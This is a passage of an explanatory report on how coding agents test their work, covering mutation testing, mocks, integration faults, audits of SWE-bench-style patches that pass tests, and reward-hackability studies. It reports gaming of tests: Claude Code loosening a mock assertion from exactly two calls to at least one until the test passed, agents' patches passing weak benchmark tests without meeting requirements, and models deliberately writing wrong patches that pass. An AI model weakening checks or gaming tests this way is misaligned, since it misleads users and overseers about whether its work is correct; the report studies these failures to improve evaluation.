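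A larger problem is that these scores are calculated as if the existing program were correct, whereas an agent testing its own fix may be testing a faulty one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examined that situation, starting with 73,785 faulty programs written by language models. It discarded those that almost any test would expose and kept the one with the hardest fault to detect for each task, leaving 6,066. It then built suites from model-written tests, adding tests until each suite matched the full pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

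On average, these suites triggered about a third of the faults, meaning that at least one test made the program give a wrong answer. They detected only 1% to 2%, because the tests' expected answers were usually wrong too. When the researchers hid the code and had models write the expected answers from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. The rates are low partly because the study kept only hard faults. Still, the gap between triggering and detecting suggests that an agent that works out the right answer by reading its own code may write tests that trigger a fault and pass anyway.

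### Using the survivors

A passing suite gives an agent little reason to keep working on its tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. A list of surviving mutants gives the agent specific gaps to fix. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes MUTGEN, which puts mutation results into the model's prompt. In one example, a suite of 13 tests for a date checker killed 70% of 30 mutants. Some survivors were shifted boundaries, like the one in the shop, in code the tests had run. Benchmark designers can use survivors as well. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests for 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept at least one altered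 version of the reference patch.

Running a ten-minute suite on 1,000 mutants, one after another, takes almost seven days. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) explains that Google therefore mutates only the code that a developer is changing, and shows some of the surviving mutants during code review. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) adds that Google caps the number shown at seven times the number of files in the change, so that reviewers don't stop reading them. According to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, Google had by then reported testing 1.1 million mutants and showing 150,000 to developers, with an average usefulness rate of 75%.

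Meta has since had language models write the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that plants faults related to a particular concern, in this case privacy, and writes tests for those that the existing suite misses. Applied to 10,795 classes, it produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. In trials by the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A test that kills a mutant can catch at least one fault, but engineers still have to decide whether that fault matters.

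### What a perfect score leaves out

Mutation operators only change code that exists. If the shop's owner had also asked the agent to charge full shipping on overseas orders and it had forgotten, there would be no line about overseas orders to mutate, and the three tests would still score 100%.

Mutation testing also treats the program's current behaviour as correct. Suppose the owner had asked for free shipping on orders of more than 50, and the agent misread this as at least 50. The first mutant in the table would then be the correct program. The third test would reject it, and this would raise the mutation score.

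The fault may also lie outside the code that the tool mutates. In Yang and colleagues' database session, the fault was in the initialization routine, not in the calls that the agent added. If the agent had tested those calls with a mock and mutated only the lines it had added, deleting a call would have made a test fail. The suite could then have earned a perfect mutation score without detecting the fault.

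## Integration studies, mocks and faults between components

Two components can each work as intended and still fail when they run together. Suppose an online shop sends the number 40 to a card service to charge 40 euros, but the service interprets the number as cents. The shop's unit tests check that it sends 40, and the service's unit tests check that it charges 40 cents when it receives 40. Both suites pass, but the customer is charged 40 cents instead of 40 euros.

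Components can disagree about much more than units:

| Mismatch | What the shop does | What it meets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Writes 3 April as 03/04 | The courier's system reads the month first | The courier books 4 March |
| Call order | Confirms a payment, then requests authorization | The card service requires authorization first | Every payment fails |
| Configuration | Uses the address of the card service's test server | The test server accepts every card and moves no money | Customers get their goods free |
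| Permissions | Saves each new order | The live database lets the shop's account read but not write | Every save fails |
| Schema version | Reads a column for gift messages | The live database doesn't have that column yet | The order page crashes |
| Timeout | Gives up after 2 seconds and sends the charge again | The card service takes 3 seconds | The customer pays twice |

The shop's unit tests could pass in all six cases, because a stand-in for the other component would usually behave as the shop's programmer expected. In the configuration, permissions and schema cases, the shop's code may not need changing, so a careful code review could miss the fault too.

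### Choosing tests for the connections

Tests that are adequate for each component may not be adequate for the whole program, and running every path through the program is seldom practical. *Integration Testing Based on Software Couplings* (Jin and Offutt, 1995) proposes less demanding criteria based on coupling, the way one unit of a program depends on another. It distinguishes 12 levels of coupling, from no connection to shared global variables. For most of the criteria, the tester lists each place where the calling unit last sets a value before passing it on, and each place where the receiving unit first uses that value. For every such pair, some test must follow a path from the first place to the second.

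This rule would have exposed the divide-by-zero crash in the gift-card shop. Suppose the first component passes the parcel count to the second in a call. The first component sets the count in two places, one for gift cards and one for everything else. The second uses it only in the division, so there are two pairs to cover. The two tests that took every branch covered only the pair for the book. Covering the other pair requires a test in which a gift card's count of 0 reaches the division, and that test crashes.

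The number of pairs stays manageable. Lecture slides by Praphamontripong (2024) show a call with two last definitions and two first uses, which makes four pairs. A chain of ten components has nine connections, so at four pairs each a tester would have 36 pairs to cover, compared with 1,024 paths. However, covering the pairs can miss a fault that depends on what three components do at once.

Jin tried the method by hand on Mistix, a 533-line program based on the Unix file system. The program contained 21 faults planted for earlier research, 12 of which could show up in integration testing. Jin's 37 tests found 11 of those 12, while 72 tests that other researchers had derived from the program's specification found 7. Jin and Offutt rightly call the result preliminary, since it comes from one small program and one tester.

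A second approach adapts mutation testing. Delamaro, Maldonado and Mathur (2001) observed in *Interface Mutation* that researchers had proposed several criteria for judging unit tests but that integration tests lacked them. Their method plants faults only where functions exchange data. Delamaro, Maldonado and colleagues (1998) had already described it and tried it out in *Interface Mutation Test Adequacy Criterion*. Some mutants change the call itself by removing it, deleting an argument, swapping two arguments or adding 1 to one of them. Others change the code inside the called function, but take effect only when the call comes from the connection under test.

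Suppose the shop calls a function that calculates the shipping fee from an order's price and weight, in that order. One mutant swaps the two arguments. To kill it, the tests need an order whose fee changes when the arguments are swapped, so an order with a price of 20 and a weight of 20 wouldn't work. A test that replaces the fee function with a mock could also kill this mutant, by checking the arguments the mock receives. But it couldn't kill any mutant inside the fee function, because it never runs that function.

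Delamaro and colleagues tried interface mutation on SPACE, a program for the European Space Agency with 135 functions and 444 connections between them, and concluded that it revealed faults effectively with reasonable effort. SPACE's developers had recorded 33 faults over the program's life. Only three were mismatches between modules, while twenty involved wrong equations or data that the code accessed or stored incorrectly. Tests of the connections can still catch some of those twenty, because a wrong equation inside one function can send a wrong value to the next.

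### What fails in production

Faults that reach users are a better guide than planted ones. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines, including Cassandra and HBase. Almost all of the failures could be reproduced with three or fewer machines, and 77% could be reproduced by a unit test. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 92% came from mishandling errors that the software had already detected. In some, the error-handling code was empty or only logged the error.

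These figures suggest that tests of less than the full system can catch some production failures, but the figures come from hindsight. Engineers can write a unit test that replays a failure once they know which events caused it and in what order, though it is harder to think of that sequence beforehand.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines 120 failures between separate systems, drawn from seven open-source systems that companies often run together, such as Spark and Hive. About half concerned data that one system passed to another, and about a third concerned configuration or monitoring. These failures were caused by discrepancies between two systems, so an engineer who examined only one of the systems could not have understood them. The researchers searched specifically for such cases, so the sample doesn't show what share of all production failures they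 make up.

### A payment method that calls the bank too often

A mock replaces a dependency with the test author's belief about how it behaves. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the usefulness of a mocked test depends on what it checks. In the paper's example, a method asks a bank to authorize a charge of 150. The method may make up to three requests, but should retry only if a request times out.

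In the test, a mock object replaces the bank. Stubs set its responses, so that the first request times out and the second succeeds. A mock assertion checks how the method used the bank, in this case that it made exactly two requests for the right card and amount. An ordinary assertion checks that the method returns success.

The correct method returns success as soon as the second request succeeds. A faulty version stores the success but doesn't leave the loop, so it sends the bank a third request. Both versions return success, so both pass the ordinary assertion, and only the check on the number of requests catches the fault. With a real bank, the third request could place a second hold on the customer's money.

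Even the stricter test relies on the assumption that a request to the bank has no effect if it times out. A real bank might authorize the charge but respond too late. The "correct" method would then retry, the bank might authorize a second charge, and the test would still pass. Someone has to read the bank's documentation or try the real service to find out whether this can happen.

### What agents' mocks miss

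Ning and colleagues built MockBench, a benchmark of 165 test suites for Java and Python code. They removed the mock objects, stubs and mock assertions from each suite and had six language models and three coding agents rewrite them. The agents could run the tests and revise their work, while the models had one attempt. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the best comparison is with that model without an agent.

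| | Test cases passed, Java | Test cases passed, Python | Planted faults caught, Java | Planted faults caught, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44.1% | 86.5% | 68.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.2% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 89.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 96.0% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| OpenCode | 83.1% | 82.8% | 60.0% | 81.9% |

The planted faults resemble those used in interface mutation: a duplicated or missing call, a changed argument, a call that shouldn't happen, or two calls in the wrong order. The researchers kept only faults that the original mock assertions caught and the ordinary assertions missed, and they scored only suites that passed.

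On Java, running the tests greatly helped the agents get them to pass but didn't make the tests consistently better at catching faults. On Python, DeepSeek by itself caught more faults than any of the agents. The agent whose Python tests passed most often, mini-SWE-agent, caught the fewest.

The researchers also scored fidelity, or how closely the new parts matched the originals, from 0 to 100. The agents were good at choosing what to mock, scoring 80 to 86, but worse at deciding what the mocks should return. On Python, they scored 49 to 50 for stubs, compared with 64 for DeepSeek alone. On Java, they scored 57 to 67 for mock assertions, compared with 70. The Java comparison is probably unfair to the agents, because the researchers could score only tests that ran, and DeepSeek alone got fewer than half of its Java tests to pass, presumably the easier ones. The fault counts are better evidence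 than the fidelity scores, because a missed fault is a real loss, while a mock can differ from the original without being wrong.

A task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system, shows how an agent can lose a check while repairing a test. The original test required exactly two calls to a function that returns a database's version. Claude Code first changed this to require exactly one call, and the test failed. It then required at least one call, and the test passed but could no longer detect a third call. With the same edit, the bank test would pass despite the faulty payment method.

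Stubs can also oversimplify the components they replace. In a task from Apollo, a configuration system, one function decides whether a gradual release applies to a particular user. The original stub returned true for only one combination of inputs, while an agent's stub returned true for everyone. Code that ignored which user it was handling could pass with the agent's stub.

More time helped the agents produce passing tests. With 60 seconds per suite, an average of 10.5% of their Java test cases and 5.5% of their Python ones passed. With 600 seconds, the figures were 92.4% and 91.4%. But doubling the limit from 300 to 600 seconds did not improve fidelity. The average score for stubs fell from 69 to 62 on Java and from 49 to 47 on Python, and the scores for mock assertions also fell slightly. This makes sense because an agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong, but seldom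 what the dependency would really have returned, and loosening the assertion can be the quickest way to make the test pass.

To imitate an unavailable service, MockBench removed the dependencies' code from the agents' workspace. This made the task harder because the agents couldn't look up how those dependencies behaved. GPT-5.5, working alone, caught 91% of the planted faults on Java and 96% on Python, so agents built on a stronger model might do better than these three.

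### How often agents use mocks, and when they should

Agents seem to add mocks more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Agents had written or co-written 48,563 of them. About 23% of the agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits. Among the commits that added or changed test files, 36% of those by agents added at least one new mock, compared with 26% of the rest.

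Part of the gap reflects which projects use agents. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same repository, the difference was small in projects with at least 50 agent commits (medians of 36% for agents and 28% for others) and negligible in projects with 10 to 49. They identified agents by the author names credited on each commit, so agent work that a developer committed without that credit counts as human. They counted every kind of stand-in as a mock and did not judge whether the test needed one.

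Some agents were following instructions. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, tells agents to mock external services, and it was among the projects where agents added the most mocks. The guidance file of browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, forbids mocks for anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which didn't seem to fall under the exception. Most projects give agents no guidance on mocks. In October 2025, GitHub had about 112,000 CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for Claude Code. About 102,000 of them mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

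Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and by isolating components they make it easier to tell which one caused a failure. They are often the only practical option. Ning and colleagues cite a study by Spadini and colleagues in which developers introduced 83% of mock-using tests because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. A coding agent may have no password for the live database, and its developer may prefer not to give it one.

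A mock can also produce a failure on demand. The real bank may rarely time out, but a stub can do so on every run, which lets a tester check how the shop responds. Such tests are well worth having, because many of the catastrophic failures in Yuan and colleagues' study came from poor error handling.

The main risk is that the mock stops matching the real dependency, or never matched it. Hora and Robbes point out that this is hard to prevent when the real code keeps changing. One remedy is to record the real dependency's responses and have the mock replay them. The mock is then based on observed behavior instead of a guess, but someone must be able to run the dependency at least once, and the recording goes out of date when the dependency changes.

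### 828 passing tests and an idle agent

In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes a feature that failed because nobody had built a connection it needed. Raph started SAM, an open-source platform for running coding agents on a user's own cloud servers, and manages the agents that write most of its code. This is a single account from the project itself, largely drafted with an agent, and it ends by inviting readers to try the product, but it is specific about what failed and why.

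When a user submitted a task, SAM was supposed to set up a machine, start Claude Code on it and send Claude Code the task. Agents built this feature in eight pull requests, each with its own tests, and an automated reviewer checked every one. On 28 February, Raph submitted a task in the first real test of the finished feature. SAM set up the machine and the workspace, registered a session and marked the task as in progress. No messages followed, and the logs showed no errors. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found that Claude Code was at an empty prompt and had never received the task.

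The platform called `createAgentSessionOnNode`, which sent a request that only added a session to a list, although the function's name suggests that it starts an agent. Claude Code started only when someone opened the workspace in a browser, and the first instruction had to come from that browser, so the feature could not run unattended as intended.

The 828 tests covered the frontend, the part of SAM that users see, and the other parts had tests of their own. The tests correctly showed, for example, that the platform moved through its steps in order and that the machine registered a session on request. But none of them submitted a task and checked that an agent received it. Each of the eight pieces of work was built on the assumption that another piece would deliver the task, and the specification wrongly stated that the existing code for starting agents worked.

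Standard integration criteria might not have helped much. Coupling-based testing derives its requirements from existing calls, and interface mutation changes those calls. If no code passes the task to Claude Code, there is no pair to cover and no argument to swap. To find this fault, a tester had to start from what the user wanted, submit a task and check whether the agent did any work.

Raph argues that agents make such gaps more likely because they build what a specification describes without asking about what it leaves out. This is plausible, but the account includes no comparison with a human team, and people forget to connect components too. The repair added about 629 lines across 17 files, including a new request that starts Claude Code and gives it the task. SAM now requires at least one test of each feature that follows the whole route from the user's input to the result. If one test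 can't cover the route, the developers must test each boundary along it and write down what remains untested.

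## Audits of benchmark patches that passed their tests

Each benchmark task comes with a reference patch, so researchers can check whether an agent's passing patch does the same job. Researchers in automated program repair made such checks long before coding agents existed. In 2015, Martinez and colleagues read 84 test-passing patches for bugs in Java programs and judged only 11 correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of the test-passing patches they examined only deleted the affected functionality. Wang and colleagues point out that these findings may not apply to agents on SWE-bench, because those agents don't see the benchmark's tests, while the earlier repair tools had access to them.

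### Patches that differ from the reference patch

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues reported on 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They first ran each project's full test suite, including the files that the benchmark skips. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed.

PatchDiff prompts a language model with a plausible patch and the reference patch to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the plausible patches. These patches behave differently from the reference patch, but they can still be correct. Some later papers, including Li and colleagues' *Probe to Generate*, wrongly cite the figure as the share of patches that are incorrect.

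Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions lacked enough detail. One undecided patch was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which raised an error when a user tried to save a figure object. The agent's patch removes the error, but a reloaded figure no longer has its canvas, the object that draws it. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, and it is unclear from the issue which behavior the user wanted.

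Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of plausible patches are wrong, based on the 22 incorrect patches plus those that PatchDiff missed but that failed the full test suites. This estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise it to about 31%.

Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, and six resolved it only for some inputs. Half of the 22 passed every test the developers had written.

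### Adding tests to the benchmark

Reading patches by hand is slow and must be repeated for every new agent, so several groups have instead added tests to the benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Tests from UTBoost, an earlier system by two of the same researchers, rejected 105 of them, or about 1%. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. Under the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

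SWE-ABS first has a model write new tests, including some for relevant lines that the existing tests don't run. It then plants faults in the reference patch and writes tests to catch the faulty versions that still pass. Such tests catch a fault in one Django task, where the fix gives a database password to another program that accepts only text. The benchmark's test uses a text password, and 25 patches pass it but fail when the password is a number. The fault is real, but a user whose password is stored as text would never notice it.

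Li and colleagues' system, PROBE, also works from faulty versions of the reference patch. It added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks, and the scores of ten top agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. In one example, the task was to change the output format of a Django function that escapes special characters in text for a web page. A second function takes escaped text and turns any web addresses in it into links. An agent called Trae changed only the first function, so the second was still written for the old format. Trae's patch passed the developers' test, which checked only the first function, but failed PROBE's test, which ran both in sequence.

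A suite that rejects more patches may be rejecting correct ones, because some of its tests may require details that only the reference patch has. Yu and colleagues inspected their own tests and found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected those tests by hand before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving those tasks out instead would have lowered the figure to about 15%. PROBE is meant to catch over-strict tests automatically. It rewrites the reference patch in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discards any test that then fails.

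### How TestJack audits a passing patch

UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PROBE add the same tests for every agent. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that examines each passing patch and writes tests for suspected faults in it. Yao and colleagues call one agent's attempt at one task a trial.

The method assumes that three sets of behaviour are nested:

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

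B(T₀) is the behaviour that the benchmark's tests check, B(P) is what the task description requires, and B(G) is what the program does with the reference patch. Suppose the earlier rule, free shipping for orders of 50 or more, were a benchmark task, again with tests only for orders of 80 and 20. Suppose also that the reference patch added a line to the receipt.

| Behaviour | Tests check it | Task requires it | Reference patch does it |
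|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 80 ships free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An order of exactly 50 ships free | No | Yes | Yes |
| The receipt says "Free delivery!" | No | No | Yes |

PatchDiff finds differences in patches that pass their tests, but people have to decide which ones are errors. For example, charging shipping on an order of exactly 50 is an error, while leaving the receipt unchanged is only a difference.

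TestJack looks for what its authors call a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

- It checks something that the task requires.
- It passes with the reference patch.
- It fails with the agent's patch.

The first condition excludes tests of the receipt. The second guards against tests with a wrong expected answer.

Two agents, both running on GPT-5.5, carry out the audit. The first works through five steps:

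1. It builds three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. Any benchmark test that passes on the third copy is no evidence of a fix.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
3. It searches the patch for code that no test runs, for signs of gaming and for ordinary defects, using mutation testing to decide where to look first.
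4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and checks that the test fails with the agent's patch and passes with the reference patch.
5. It reports a verdict, with the requirement that each fault violates and the reason the benchmark missed it.

The second agent then compares each test with the task description and rejects any that require more than the description does. If at least one test remains, the trial counts as refuted.

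One audited trial came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The task required Navidrome, a music server, to track the image files that belong to each album. Its description explicitly required a new database column for the files' locations. The agent, running on GPT-5.6, wrote the code that finds the images and added a matching field to the program's definition of an album, but never created the column. The benchmark ran only one test, which checked that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. The patch passed because the scan doesn't use the database.

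TestJack's witness test set up a temporary database with Navidrome's own setup code and looked for the column. It found the column with the reference patch but not with the agent's. Navidrome's existing database tests also fail with the agent's patch, and the error message names the missing column. The benchmark doesn't run those tests for this task.

### One in three passing trials

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing trials by recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models on five benchmarks. TestJack refuted 1,545 of these (34.4%). Counting them as failures lowers the solve rate across all 8,862 trials from 50.6% to 33.2%.

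| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the refuted trials, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from pull requests. Its tasks are long, though, which probably gives an agent more requirements to miss.

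One DeepSWE task, for the web library HTTPX, requires a new way to store cookies that works anywhere the library accepts cookies. The official tests supply the new store only when they create a client, the object that sends requests. TestJack instead supplied it with a single request, and nine of the 42 trials that had passed the official tests crashed. Other tests exposed failures in another 15.

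The audit can miss faulty patches and reject good ones. If the reference patch omits a requirement, any test of that requirement fails on it and TestJack discards the test, so the audit misses other patches with the same omission. A model also decides whether the task requires what each test checks. If it wrongly accepts a test of something the task doesn't require, TestJack will refute good patches that fail that test.

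Unclear task descriptions make it hard to judge whether a patch is correct. A task for Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces, asks for a flag that shows whether a log window is following the end of the log. The description allows either value when automatic scrolling is off and the log is empty. The reference patch sets the flag to false in that case, but the patches in all 30 trials that Yao and colleagues audited set it to true, since the window is already at the end.

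When more than half of the models skip a requirement that the task description doesn't state, Yao and colleagues blame the description rather than the trial. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have unclear descriptions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could excuse real faults, because models may share a misreading or skip work that earns no credit.

TestJack's results seem to depend on the audit procedure. A cheaper version audits at most three trials per task and runs the tests it finds on the rest. On three benchmarks, it caught 72% of the trials the full audit had refuted, at 15% of the cost. But it refuted 1,863 trials in total, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and the full audit had cleared about half of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions.

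The audits of SWE-bench Verified also produced different results. TestJack refuted 7.6% of passing trials, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, and SWE-ABS rejected 19.8%. The audits examined different agents, and TestJack's trials came from a much newer model, which may have written better patches. SWE-ABS also took its expected answers from the reference patch, which may explain some of the gap.

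### Tasks that would accept a wrong patch

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many tasks would accept a wrong patch if someone searched for one. The latest version, from November 2026, covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. A model tried to write patches that passed each task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran every passing patch and the reference patch on a few inputs, and counted the task if any passing patch gave a different result from the reference.

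The rate depends on which model searches. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. These figures include differences on inputs that the issue never mentions. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% when limited to inputs that the issue describes. The models had access to the tests and part of the reference patch. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

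Rajan's first version reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. In three of its 14 tasks, the only patches accepted were the reference fix or a trivially reworded copy. The model was supposed to write a wrong patch but wrote the correct one, which Rajan discovered only by comparing its patches with the reference fixes.

These rates describe what the tests allow, but an agent trying to solve the issue may seldom exploit it. Rajan compared the results with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks for which Sonnet 5.5 had found a wrong patch than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because those tasks were easier to pass by any means, and weak tests seem to have contributed only modestly.

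Rajan also audited patches that had been used as training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of agent runs that its developers had used to train a coding model, keeping each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewed the 169 and judged 91 harmless, 18 unclear and 60 wrong, or 6.9% of the 873.

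A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The same approach gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample from a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. In one wrong fix from R2E-Gym, a program set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the user had chosen the option that should prevent this. Rajan makes no claim about how such examples affect models trained on them.

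### Two audits of DeepSWE

In audits of DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues' TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing trials, while Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%).

The two audits found differences at about the same rate, but Rajan's counted far fewer of them as errors. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference patch on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models then screened those patches, and both marked 47 of them wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. TestJack refutes a trial if one valid test fails, however small the fault, whereas Rajan requires three model verdicts and calls the result a lower bound.

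Other differences between the audits may also matter. Rajan used a later version of DeepSWE, left out tasks that already had fixes and examined only the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches. But the choice of what to count probably explains much of the gap. A user who asked for ten things and got nine might agree with either audit, depending on what was missing.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

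A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unfit to use. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work.

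Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to show much about passing patches in general. One of the four got the core functionality wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that passed, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The estimate is rough, and both projects have unusually high standards.

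A larger review, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They also reviewed patches by human developers, which let METR adjust for inconsistency in their decisions. daily.dev's summary of the review, which has the same title, lists poor code quality, damage to other code and failures of core functionality among the reasons for rejection.

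Maintainers may turn down working code for its style, so the result doesn't mean that half of passing patches are wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The newest agents tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

METR sent maintainers only the patches that had passed and assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed. This assumption favours the benchmark, but METR considered it reasonable because engineers had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published evidence that the screening had missed many of these tests.

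### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and sometimes had nothing to do with the issue, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, of which OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, which one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. These were the hardest tasks for that model, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark even if all the others are sound.

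In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working patch that uses a different name fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

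OpenAI also found that models could recall some reference patches from their training data. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

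Tests can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones, and these errors can cancel out in a benchmark score. Suppose an agent writes correct patches for 600 of 1,000 tasks, and the tests reject 60 of those but accept 60 wrong ones. The agent's score is 60%, which matches its true success rate, yet one in ten of its passing patches is wrong. An accurate score is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular patch works.

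Adding tests to block wrong patches can easily cause correct ones to be rejected. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches the audit had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Their faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. SWE-ABS, PROBE and TestJack catch such mistakes by running new tests on the reference patch, but a test that passes there may still reject a different correct patch.

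A new test may also fail to catch the wrong patch it was written for. Rajan had a second model judge whether each test would reject the patch it targeted, then ran the tests. Running them settled 61 of the model's positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In the run without the reference-patch check, the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks according to the model, but only one when Rajan ran them.

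## Experiments on what agents build when a check is available

On SWE-bench, agents can't run the tests that decide their score, but in everyday work they often can, and they can keep editing until those tests pass. Several experiments from 2026 gave agents such a check and compared the score with what the agents had built.

### A data table in a new framework

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe one such experiment. Agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, in the web framework Angular. The original uses React, a rival framework. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The new version had to be a library of components that other developers could use in their own pages. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks,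 not "monolithic demos".

The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification, so they had little room to misunderstand how the table should behave. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests that click and type in a real browser as a user would. A library displays nothing until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page. Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

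There were three conditions:

- No access: the agent had to test its own work and stop when it judged the work complete.
- Access with a warning: the agent could run the tests, but only as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- Access without the warning: the agent could stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

GitHub's Copilot CLI did the task three times in each condition with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5, which makes 18 runs.

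| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with unused or missing library parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
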